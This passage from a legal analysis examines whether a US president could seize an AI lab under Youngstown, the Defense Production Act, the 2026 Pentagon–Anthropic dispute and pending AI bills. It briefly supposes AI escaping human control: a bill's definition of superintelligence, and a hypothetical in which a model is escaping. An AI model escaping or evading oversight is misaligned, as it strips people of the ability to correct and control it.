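The lab's best reply is to argue from the laws that remain instead of treating the lapse as a refusal in its own right. Two of Jackson's three policies survived the expiry of Title II: the Selective Service Act's power to seize a plant that fails to fill a compulsory order, and the Taft-Hartley procedure. Congress also kept the active titles of the Defense Production Act. On this argument, legislation still covers the field, and 1953 helps show how, because Congress used a single law to end requisition and keep priority orders and production incentives as its ways of getting what it needed from industry.

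An argument based on the 1953 law avoids the main objections to relying on failed bills. The law passed both chambers and Eisenhower signed it, as *Chadha* requires. Even Tribe, who distrusts arguments from silence, would let a court consider what Congress dropped while passing a law. But by the reasoning of *Murdock*, dropping a provision does not enact its opposite. The omission helps show that the surviving titles contain no power to requisition, but the other laws are needed to show that a seizure would conflict with what Congress wants.

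How large a gap Title II's lapse left in the statutes also depends on what the president wants from the lab. If he wants it to supply the military and it refuses, Congress's 1948 law on compulsory orders still provides a method, and a president who ignored it would be close to Truman's position. If he wants to stop the lab from training a model he considers dangerous, the lapse changes little. Title II let the government take property it needed to use, and it probably never covered a takeover meant to prevent something.

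The gap lies between these two. A president might want a lab's data centers for a defense project when the government has placed no order for the lab to refuse. Title II was written for that situation. With the title gone, he can argue that no provision of the act now covers it, which moves the case some way towards the zone of twilight. The lab can reply that Congress had a procedure for this and chose not to keep it. On Rehnquist's view that presidential actions fall along a spectrum, a judge could count that choice against the president without calling it a prohibition.

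The lapse also weakens the president's argument. Vinson's dissent had used Title II in Truman's favor, reasoning that a Congress that let presidents requisition equipment and condemn land for defense could hardly have meant to prohibit a seizure that its own defense program urgently needed. The Court later gave that kind of reasoning more support in *Dames & Moore*, where it looked to related statutes for signs that Congress accepted broad presidential action. A president could have cited Title II as such a sign if it were still in force, but since it lapsed in 1953, presidents have had to find other evidence.

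## Powers over companies that Congress left in force

Some of that evidence is in statutes that still let the government give orders to companies and, in two cases, take over their plants. A president who seized an AI lab on the terms Congress set would be in the first zone. But if Congress allowed seizure only on certain terms, it probably meant to withhold the power otherwise, and a president who ignored those terms would be in the third zone.

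Congress has granted presidents a narrow power to seize companies, so the claim that it has refused to let them do so is too broad. The argument has to be that Congress withheld any broader power.

### Orders under Title I

The main section of Title I of the Defense Production Act, listed in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them ahead of its other work. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense.

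The Pentagon routinely uses the priority power. According to NDIA, a defense industry association, the Pentagon gives the vast majority of its contracts a "DO" rating, which puts them ahead of unrated orders. A few programs get a "DX" rating, which puts them ahead of DO orders too. The Act provides criminal penalties for companies that disobey.

The section does not let officials take possession of a company or run it. The priority power also excludes "contracts of employment", so a president could not use it to make a lab's engineers stay and work for the government.

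Allocation comes closer to a takeover. A president could try to allocate all of a lab's computing capacity to government projects, so that the owners kept their data centers but couldn't use them. The history of the Act is evidence against reading "allocation" that broadly. In 1950 Congress put the allocation of facilities in Title I and their requisition in Title II. If allocating a factory had included taking it, Congress would have had little need for Title II.

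The 1953 law that ended requisition also restricted the use of Title I in the civilian market. To control the general distribution of a material in that market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military cannot otherwise get what it needs without seriously disrupting the market. In 1991 Congress expanded Title I by adding "services" to the things he can allocate. This helps a president who wants access to a model, since labs usually sell access as a service, but it gives him no new power to take possession of one.

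Title I of the Defense Production Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the Act that never expire, and the main section of Title I is not among them.

### Taking a plant that disobeys an order

The power to seize plants under the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the three statutory policies Jackson cited in the steel case, has no such deadline. An official copy of the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* from April 2026 still contains the section and gives no expiry date. A president who wanted to use it would go through these steps:

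1. He determines that national security calls for prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces.
2. If the order will cost more than $25 million, he notifies the armed services committees of both chambers and waits for 60 days of session.
3. He places the order with a company capable of filling it, and tells the company that he is using this section.
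4. The company refuses or fails to give the order precedence, to fill it on time, or to supply what he ordered at the price the law allows.
5. He takes "immediate possession" of any plant, mine or other facility of that company, and a government agency operates it to produce what the government requires.

The government must pay a fair rent. Anyone who willfully refuses to fill the order or give it precedence commits a felony and faces up to three years in prison. The section's text also requires the president to consult the National Security Resources Board, but a 1953 reorganization abolished both the board and that duty.

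Congress added the 60-day wait in 1973, so Truman would not have faced it. The $25 million threshold is low for this industry. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, for example, was worth up to $200 million.

The 60-day waiting period is legally vulnerable because it was meant to give either chamber time to block the order by resolution, and *Chadha* has since made single-chamber vetoes invalid. The government could argue that the waiting period is therefore invalid too. A lab would reply that notice is still useful because Congress can pass a law during the 60 days.

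A president could also avoid the wait by keeping the order small. As worded, the section doesn't require the seizure to be proportionate to the order, so a lab that refused a $20 million order could lose a data center worth far more.

The second seizure statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". Like the first, it requires an order before a seizure. If the company refuses to comply, the president can take a plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or that could readily be converted to make them, and the government pays rent. Congress enacted the current version in 1993 to replace similar older provisions. A year later it let the president act through the head of any department instead of only the secretary of defense. So Congress was still legislating on seizure forty years after Title II lapsed, and it kept the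 requirement that a company first disobey an order.

A president might claim that the country already meets the wartime condition. In April 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend a Pentagon measure against Anthropic. The court referred to "an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. But the judges were weighing how a suspension would harm each side, not deciding whether the United States was "in time of war" under a law on seizing factories.

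### Whether the wording fits an AI lab

The phrase "articles or materials" in the 1948 section suits shells and steel better than AI. Access to a model through the internet is a service, and the section doesn't mention services. Congress added the word "services" to Title I in 1991 but has never added it to the 1948 section. Model weights are a closer case, because the government could order a copy on a storage drive and call the drive an article, though it would want the drive for the information on it.

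The phrase "exclusively for the use of the armed forces" is a smaller obstacle. A lab could object that it sells the same model to everyone. The government would answer that the condition concerns what Congress authorized it to buy, and that the copies it ordered would go only to the military. The government would still have to show that Congress had authorized that purchase.

A data center is probably an "other facility", but the section covers only the facilities of the company that disobeyed. If a lab that rents computing capacity from a cloud provider refused an order, the president could take the lab's own buildings, but he would have a much weaker claim to the provider's data center. To take the data center, he might have to place a separate order with the provider, which could agree to fill it.

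The section also lets the government operate a plant only to produce things. A president could not easily describe shutting down a dangerous training run, or keeping spies away from the weights, as producing articles for the armed forces.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest test of these powers was Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

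In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a contract term permitting "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he warned, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

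Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Formal designations followed in March. The government did not carry out its threat to force the company to work for it.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it was challenging one designation in the D.C. Circuit, while a California judge had temporarily blocked the other in March. The government appealed that order to the Ninth Circuit.

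On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and violated the procurement law the government relied on. She also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the government had violated the separation of powers.

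The D.C. Circuit, however, ruled against Anthropic on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would agree, because it had reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

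These cases are about excluding a supplier, so they are of little help in deciding whether a president can take one over. The threats that led to them are somewhat more informative. Hegseth badly wanted something from an AI lab and had set it a deadline, but he threatened to compel it under a statute. He did not claim that the president could take what he wanted without one.

### What Title I could have compelled

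If the Pentagon had carried out its threat, the result would have depended on whether it demanded a product Anthropic already sold or a new one. Rozenshtein considered two possible demands.

The milder demand was for Claude without the contractual restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same model on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions were part of its service and that it offered Claude to no customer without them. Under the Act's regulations, a company can reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considered the question open but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

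The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the restrictions on military use as purely contractual and said Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Those facts would help the government on this point, because removing the restrictions would have left the model unchanged. But the record also contains Anthropic's explanation that its training and testing had not made Claude safe for those two uses. On that view, the government was demanding a product that did not yet exist.

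The more extreme demand was that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. The government's best textual support for this is the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who notes that some agencies believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies don't ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it had intended this. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a lab's training choices count as expression.

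Rozenshtein's closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York treated Congress's decision not to grant a power as a reason to rule against the government, saying that it wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". But the government was relying on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in court procedure. The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president compel companies, so a president relying on it would start from a stronger position.

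According to Rozenshtein, a lab would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order, but a credible threat might persuade the lab to give in before then. Officials could then gain much of the control they wanted without taking possession of anything, and no court would have to decide which zone they were in.

### The case that Congress has covered the field

A lab's lawyers would argue that these statutes are the only ways a president may compel a company to supply the military. He can require the company to fill the government's orders first. If it disobeys, he can prosecute it and, under the two seizure laws, take its plant and pay rent. Justice Jackson's objection to Truman's seizure of the steel mills would apply to any president who took the plant without first placing an order.

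Congress enacted these conditions and they are still in force, so the lab would not need to rely on a failed bill or the lapse of Title II. It could also cite *Hamdan*, the military commissions case.

The lab may have to make two arguments that conflict. Suppose the president places an order under the 1948 section, the lab refuses, and officials arrive at the data center. The lab would say that the section gives him no authority because model weights are not "articles or materials". But if the section does not cover AI models, it is harder to claim that Congress used it to settle how presidents may obtain them. Jackson did not have this problem, because steel was plainly a material and the section even has a paragraph about steel producers.

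The two positions can be reconciled if Congress meant to allow the seizure of plants only to obtain goods. That reading is convincing for a data center, which is a facility like those in the statute, but less so for a copy of a model's weights, which Congress could not have had in mind in 1948 or 1993.

The argument is weakest when the president wants to stop a training run or prevent a theft, because he can say that Congress wrote these laws to deal with supply and did not address such situations. The lab would then need evidence from outside these laws that Congress had considered takeovers for those purposes.

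### The case that broad powers invite more

The president's lawyers would draw the opposite conclusion from the same statutes. They would argue that by letting presidents compel contracts, allocate facilities and even seize plants, Congress has accepted broad presidential control of industry in an emergency, and they would cite *Dames & Moore*.

They could add that presidents have used the Defense Production Act more and more freely. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. Congress has kept renewing the Act throughout, and a president could call that acquiescence.

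But Grabow's complaint is about subsidies, which companies are glad to accept. *Dames & Moore* relied on a long history of Congress going along with the same kind of action. Renewing a law that presidents use to support companies does not show that Congress accepts presidents seizing them. Some members are also trying to narrow the Act through H.R. 7688.

The president might do better to claim that Title I itself authorizes the takeover, which would put him in the first zone. He would say he was allocating the lab's facilities "to such extent" as he thought necessary. The two seizure laws are a serious obstacle. Both let the president "take immediate possession" of a plant, so Congress evidently knows how to grant that power, and Title I has no such words. The Court reasoned similarly about tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

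Broad delegation helps the president more with measures short of seizure. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued that Washington must treat the security of the leading labs as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. They addressed their proposals to the president, which suggests that they think he can do much without waiting for Congress. Their article is evidence of informed opinion, not of what a court would allow. Still, if a president can protect a lab's model weights while its owners stay in charge, he will find it harder to persuade a judge that the emergency left him no choice but to take the company.

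## AI bills that stopped short of seizure

A president who wanted to stop a training run could argue that Congress wrote its industrial laws to secure supplies and never considered stopping AI training. A lab's lawyers would look for evidence that Congress had considered it in the AI bills members have introduced since 2024. The main bills would let officials inspect a lab, block its models, take half its stock or have its systems destroyed. None has become law, so they are limited evidence of the will of Congress.

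### Blocking a model's release

In December 2024, five senators proposed a review system close to licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) came from Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. It would have created a Commerce Department office to oversee general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and models of that size built for fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

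Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the office the results. The head of the office would have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have forbidden its release if the developer had not done enough about those risks. The developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model could have gone to prison for up to ten years, and fines for breaking the act's rules could have reached $1 million a day.

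The bill contained nothing about government possession or ownership. Developers would have had to meet security standards for their model weights but would have kept them. The attorney general would have enforced the bill by going to federal court, as he does to seek an injunction under Taft-Hartley.

In their findings, the sponsors cited 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from advanced models. This helps a lab a little, because it suggests that the five senators, unlike some members in 1941, did not leave seizure out in the belief that the president already had the power. But it also helps a president, who could say that Congress knew of a gap in the government's powers and left it open.

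Romney's group introduced the bill on 19 December, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died without a vote.

### The bill that mentions nationalization

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September, would have given the government more access to a lab's property. Every developer above the same threshold of 10^26 operations would have to take part in a testing program run by the Energy Department. On request, a developer would have to hand over whatever the program needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. A developer who refused could not release the system and would owe at least $1 million a day.

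The power to demand weights comes close to seizure, since a fine of that size leaves a lab little choice but to hand them over. But the department could ask only for what it needed to carry out the program, which is mainly for testing and evaluation. It could not use this section to run the model for the armed forces or take charge of the lab.

Hawley and Blumenthal also directed the program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". They define superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control.

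The bill gives nobody the power to carry out these options. Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary of energy would send Congress a detailed recommendation for overseeing advanced AI, and would update it every year until the program ended after seven years. The recommendation would have to include options for "scenarios of imminent concern". The word "nationalization" appears in the list of the program's tasks but not in the list of what Congress must receive. The secretary would base the recommendation on the program's work and so might well mention nationalization, but the bill would not require that.

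The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. Legisletter's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. The bill will expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Reporting to Congress in 1947 and today

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the executive report and leaves Congress to decide what to do, as Taft-Hartley did in Frankfurter's reading. One of its stated purposes is to give Congress the information it needs for federal oversight. The secretary could not change the definition of an advanced AI system without a joint resolution, which both chambers would have to pass and send to the president. Senators who wanted that much control over a definition probably did not mean to leave the president free to take over a company.

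The comparison's weakness is that Congress had already decided against granting a seizure power when it required a report in 1947. Taft had wanted to leave the question of seizure until a crisis came. Hawley and Blumenthal would have officials develop options, including nationalization, before any emergency, but would leave the question of seizure open.

If this bill became law, a president could therefore argue that Congress had treated nationalization as an open question, which would place a takeover in the zone of twilight. He might even cite the clause as evidence that Congress expected a takeover to become necessary. The lab would reply that Congress does not ask for proposals about a step it thinks the president can already take at will. That seems the more natural reading, although some of the options could rely on existing laws. That reading would still be an inference from one clause,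 with no debate like the one in 1947 to confirm it.

For now, the clause shows only what two senators were willing to put in a bill.

### Banning superintelligence and dissolving companies

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Development of advanced AI would stop until the agency had rules in place. After that, developers would have to submit plans in advance and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

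The penalties are the harshest in any of these bills. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI Superintelligence* describes as forced shutdown and legal dissolution.

These penalties might apply to companies operating today. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the ability to automate AI research, and the sponsors have said that current models can do that.

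In their summary, Sanders and Casar list no power for the government to own or run a lab. To enforce a ban on possession, officials would presumably sometimes confiscate model weights, much as police confiscate illegal drugs. But they would be acting under a statute, after a violation, and to get rid of the system rather than use it.

The owners of a lab might prefer Truman's kind of seizure to dissolution, since the steel companies got their mills back. But members of Congress who would accept dissolution might not accept a takeover. If Congress passed the ban and a president then seized a lab to keep its best system running for the government, he would defeat the law's purpose. If he seized it to shut the system down, he could say he shared Congress's goal. The lab would answer, as Jackson did in 1952, that Congress had set out its own methods and the president had used a different one.

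Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Reason reported that by November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI.

### Taking half the stock

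Another Sanders bill comes closer to taking a company from its owners. On 18 June 2026, Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold. The tax would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

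The shares would have to be new, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out. The government would therefore not take existing shares from investors, but each share would represent a smaller part of the company. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the government to own half of it. If it issued only 50, the government would own a third. Sanders's office promises the public 50 percent ownership, which implies issuing as many new shares as already exist.

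A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could use them to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. With exactly half the votes, it could stop anything that needed a majority, but it could not pass anything without the support of some private shareholders. The bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other operations, so that the public's stake would be in the AI business.

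This bill probably stops short of seizure, though only in a narrow sense. The commission would not take possession of the offices, data centers or model weights, and managers would keep running the company. But the government would get half the ownership without the owners' consent, plus a veto over major decisions.

The lab can still draw some support from Sanders's bill. Sanders wanted public control of AI companies more than almost anyone in Congress, yet he did not propose to put the president in charge of them. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them. The president's lawyers could answer that a bill about permanent ownership has no bearing on whether he may take temporary possession in an emergency.

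### The vote the argument needs

The AI equivalent of the House's 1947 vote would be a committee or floor vote against a power to seize or nationalize an AI lab.

Votes against these bills could not show that Congress had refused to grant seizure powers. Neither the Romney bill nor the Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains a power of seizure, and according to their sponsors, neither of the Sanders bills would give one to the president. If the Senate defeated the wealth fund, some senators might have objected to the tax and others to breaking up companies or paying dividends to the public, but none would have voted on what a president may do in an emergency. A lab's lawyers would have to find a vote against seizure powers on some other measure, such as an amendment to a defense bill. Without one, they would lack the kind of evidence that Black and Frankfurter used against Truman.

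The argument's third premise treats writing a bill without seizure powers as a way for Congress to withhold them, which conflates omitting seizure with rejecting it. When members propose seizure and lose, the other members have had a chance to reject it. When a bill's sponsors never propose it, the omission shows at most what the sponsors wanted, and they may have had no view on seizure. If the bill then fails, Congress hasn't adopted the bill or the omission. All the AI bills described here are at best evidence of what their sponsors wanted.

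Sponsors can leave seizure out of a bill for many reasons. Romney's group was worried about people using released models to make weapons or attack computer networks, and the government does not need to own a lab to prevent that. A sponsor who wants support from the other party might drop nationalization as too divisive, even if he likes the idea. Another might think seizure belongs in a separate emergency bill, as Taft did in 1947.

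A vote on limiting the use of the Defense Production Act against AI companies would be a poor substitute for a vote refusing seizure power. If Congress enacted the limit, a lab could rely on the statute, but a limit on rated orders would not settle whether the president could take over a company without using the act. If Congress rejected the limit, the president could cite the vote in support of a takeover, as the government benefited from rejected limits in *Dames & Moore*. Members who force a vote they are likely to lose could leave a lab worse off.

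### Measured against 1947

These bills carry some weight because they share two of the five features that made the 1947 refusal persuasive. First, they are about AI labs, so there is no need to extend a decision about machine tools to model weights. Second, their sponsors were responding to recent events. By the time Sanders and Casar wrote their bill, the Pentagon had made its threat against Anthropic, and industry leaders were asking for more government oversight. Members drafting AI bills in the autumn of 2026 almost certainly knew that the executive might try to take control of a lab.

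The other three features are missing. The closest thing to a specific seizure proposal is Hawley and Blumenthal's request for options. None of these bills has led to a vote on seizure. Most importantly, Congress has not enacted an alternative, so a court looking for the methods Congress chose for dealing with dangerous AI would find only some members' suggestions.

The 1953 lapse has roughly the opposite strengths, since the whole Congress was responsible for it but it had nothing to do with AI. A lab's lawyers would naturally present the two together, arguing that Congress gave up the general seizure power and that its members did not ask for it back when AI arrived.

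That account is reasonable, but it does not show that Congress ever refused a power to seize AI labs, and lawyers could not give a judge a date when it did. Congress decided nothing about AI labs in 1953, and the sponsors of the recent bills could not act for Congress as a whole.

### A consistent choice of other tools

Defenders of the argument can best answer by relying on the pattern across the bills rather than on any one of them. Over two Congresses, Republicans, Democrats and independents have written bills about dangerous AI, and they have repeatedly chosen to regulate the owners rather than put the president in their place. Romney's group proposed review before release, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing, and Sanders and Casar proposed a ban with prison terms. In a bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, Sanders proposed to stop construction of new data centers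 until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. House Republican Jay Obernolte drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose stated purpose is federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI.

At least one of these tools, dissolving a company, is no milder than seizure. But all of the bills would require officials to follow a procedure set by Congress. In the Romney bill, for example, an official confirmed by the Senate would make a finding and explain it to the developer, who could appeal. Frankfurter emphasized similar limits in the seizure statutes passed since 1916.

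Those statutes were law, though, while the AI bills are the work of a small number of the 535 members of Congress. Most of the others have not said what they would do about a lab that lost control of its systems. Members who oppose licensing the whole industry because they think it would slow American companies might still support a president who took over one lab in an emergency.

The same objection applies to the bolder argument that a Congress unwilling to pass even a testing requirement would never agree to a takeover. That prediction may well be right, but Congress's failure to agree on rules doesn't mean it has agreed on a limit, and Jackson thought that inertia in Congress could invite a president to act.

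The defenders can cite the sanctuary cities case as precedent for giving weight to unfinished legislation, since the Ninth Circuit treated failed bills there as part of a continuing debate. The AI bills fit that description better than they fit Frankfurter's account of 1947, because members of Congress are plainly still deciding what to do. A judge could use the bills to reject a claim that Congress had ignored the subject and left it to the president. But the Ninth Circuit's decision depended on Congress's exclusive power over spending, which a lab could not invoke against a takeover.

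So the pattern is too weak to put a president in the third zone, and it is useful mainly for answering his claim, if he makes it, that Congress has gone along with takeovers.

### What an enacted AI law would change

If Congress passed one of these bills, the lab's position would improve a great deal, even if nobody mentioned seizure in the debate. The lab could then point to an enacted procedure for dealing with dangerous AI and argue, as Jackson did about steel, that Congress had covered the field. It could also cite Clark's rule from the *Flying Fish* case. Even a textualist judge could accept both arguments.

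The Romney and Hawley–Blumenthal bills both define deployment as giving someone access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Under a law like Romney's, a president who seized a lab to stop it from releasing a model would be ignoring a method that Congress had provided. But if he seized it over a model that the lab was still training or using only internally, he could argue that the ban on release did not address his problem.

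A law like the Sanders–Casar bill would make it much harder for a president to claim that Congress had left a gap for him to fill, because it would cover development and possession as well as release, and Reason notes that it would also cover deployment inside a company. The more closely Congress regulated the labs, the weaker that claim would be. A company that lobbied successfully against a broad AI law would therefore also be giving up one of its better defenses against a takeover.

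An AI law could also help the president. If Congress let the Energy Department demand model weights for testing, an official who demanded them for that purpose would be in the first zone. If the government then kept the copy and put it to military use, the lab would have to show that the government had exceeded the statute. A president might also cite the new powers as a sign that Congress accepted broad executive control of AI, but this argument would be weaker if he had ignored the conditions on those powers.

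Congress could settle much of this in the text of the law. If an act said that nothing in it authorizes the president to take possession of a company, he could not claim that power under the act, though he could still claim it under the Constitution. An express ban on taking an AI company without an act of Congress, modeled on the Non-Detention Act, would put him in the third zone without any need to argue about failed bills. Defeating an amendment to add seizure would be weaker than a ban, but if Congress then passed the rest of the law, it would come close to repeating what it did in 1947.

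Any of these laws would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Cappelletti reported in September that Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight, including calls from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. A president who wanted to keep the option of a takeover would have another reason to veto a law that ruled it out.

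## Five hypothetical takeovers tested against the argument

Until Congress passes an AI law, a court would have to judge a takeover under the statutes and precedents that exist now. It would rely mostly on the opinions in the US Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel seizure case. The result would depend on what the president took, why, and what Congress had done beforehand. The five hypotheticals below vary those facts. No court has ruled on the seizure of an AI lab, so the verdicts are estimates.

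| Takeover | Zone | Deciding fact | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president seizes a lab that refuses contract terms | Third | He ignored the methods Congress set for compelling suppliers | Unlawful (high confidence) |
| A lab disobeys a valid order and the president follows the plant-seizure law | First | He met the law's conditions | Lawful (high confidence, if the order is valid) |
| A model is escaping and the president takes data centers for 14 days | Zone of twilight | No law or vote dealt with such an emergency | A court might let it stand for a few days (low confidence) |
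| The president seizes a lab just after Congress votes down the power | Third | Congress considered the same power and refused it | Unlawful (high confidence if Congress enacted an alternative, moderate if not) |
| The government gets a stake and board seats under pressure | None, if the consent is real | The owners agreed | The argument from refusal does not apply (moderate confidence) |

### Seizing a lab that refuses contract terms

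Suppose a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic went further. A lab refuses to let the military use its model without restrictions, and the president orders the defense secretary to take over its offices, data centers and model weights. The president cites no statute, only his powers under Article II of the Constitution. The government has not placed a compulsory order with the lab.

This case is the closest to Truman's. Congress has passed laws for getting supplies from an unwilling company, and the president has used none of them. He could have placed a rated order, or an order under the 1948 law that allows seizure once a company fails to deliver. Jackson put Truman in the third zone for much the same reason.

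The president's best answer is that those laws are about goods, that the requisition power has lapsed, and that no remaining law covers AI models. That would put him in the zone of twilight. He could also claim that only possession of the lab removes a security risk. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But the Pentagon dealt with that fear by dropping the product, which suggests that seizing the company was unnecessary.

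The president would probably lose even in the zone of twilight. An emergency would strengthen his case there, but a supplier turning down a contract is a weak example of one. If he took the lab to punish it for refusing, the owners could also bring a free-speech claim like the one Anthropic won in California. The judge in that case called the Pentagon's designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

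A president might try to seize shares instead of premises. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, describes two special shares disclosed in Anthropic's filing to go public. One lets a trust appoint a majority of the board, and the other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither carries a claim to Anthropic's economic value. Porcaro thinks the government could take control by seizing those two shares, perhaps for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. He adds that a court might be skeptical and that shareholders could argue the president needed approval from Congress.

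The lower price would not help the president on that point, because on Douglas's view only Congress can authorize a taking, whatever the price. The two surviving seizure laws also let a president take plants, not voting rights, so he would be even further from anything Congress has allowed.

### Why command of the armed forces does not rescue the seizure

In the third zone the president needs an exclusive power, which is the subject of the argument's fifth premise. One test is to imagine that Congress had barred presidents from seizing an AI lab over a contract dispute. The seizure would be lawful only if that ban were unconstitutional, which is hard to believe because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, military supply and the money to pay for property.

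Truman's lawyers relied on three clauses of Article II, and Jackson rejected all three. The first vests "the executive Power" in the president. Jackson wrote that if this covered every executive power a government can have, the framers had no reason to list minor ones, such as requiring written opinions from department heads. Another requires the president to take care that the laws be faithfully executed. Jackson set it against the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process and concluded that the president's authority reaches only as far as there is law to execute. On that reading, the clause would not authorize seizing a lab for declining a contract, because declining one breaks no law.

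The remaining clause makes the president commander in chief, and a president who seized a lab would rely on it most. Jackson gave several reasons why it does not reach domestic industry:

- The Constitution gives Congress the power to "raise and support Armies" and to "provide and maintain a Navy". The president commands the forces, but Congress has to supply them and decides how.
- Under the Third Amendment, the military may house soldiers in private homes during a war only as a law prescribes. If a president needs a statute to put troops in someone's spare room, it is hard to see why he could take a data center without one.
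- The Constitution leaves it to Congress to provide for calling out the militia against insurrections and invasions. Congress had also forbidden the president to use the army to enforce ordinary laws without express authority.
- Truman had sent troops to Korea on his own authority, and his lawyers argued that this gave him power to seize the steel they needed. Jackson found that doctrine "sinister and alarming", because a president could then increase his control over the country by committing its forces abroad.

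Justice Jackson concluded that the military may not, without support in law, seize persons or property "because they are important or even essential" to the armed forces. He wrote that the title of Commander in Chief did not also make the president "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

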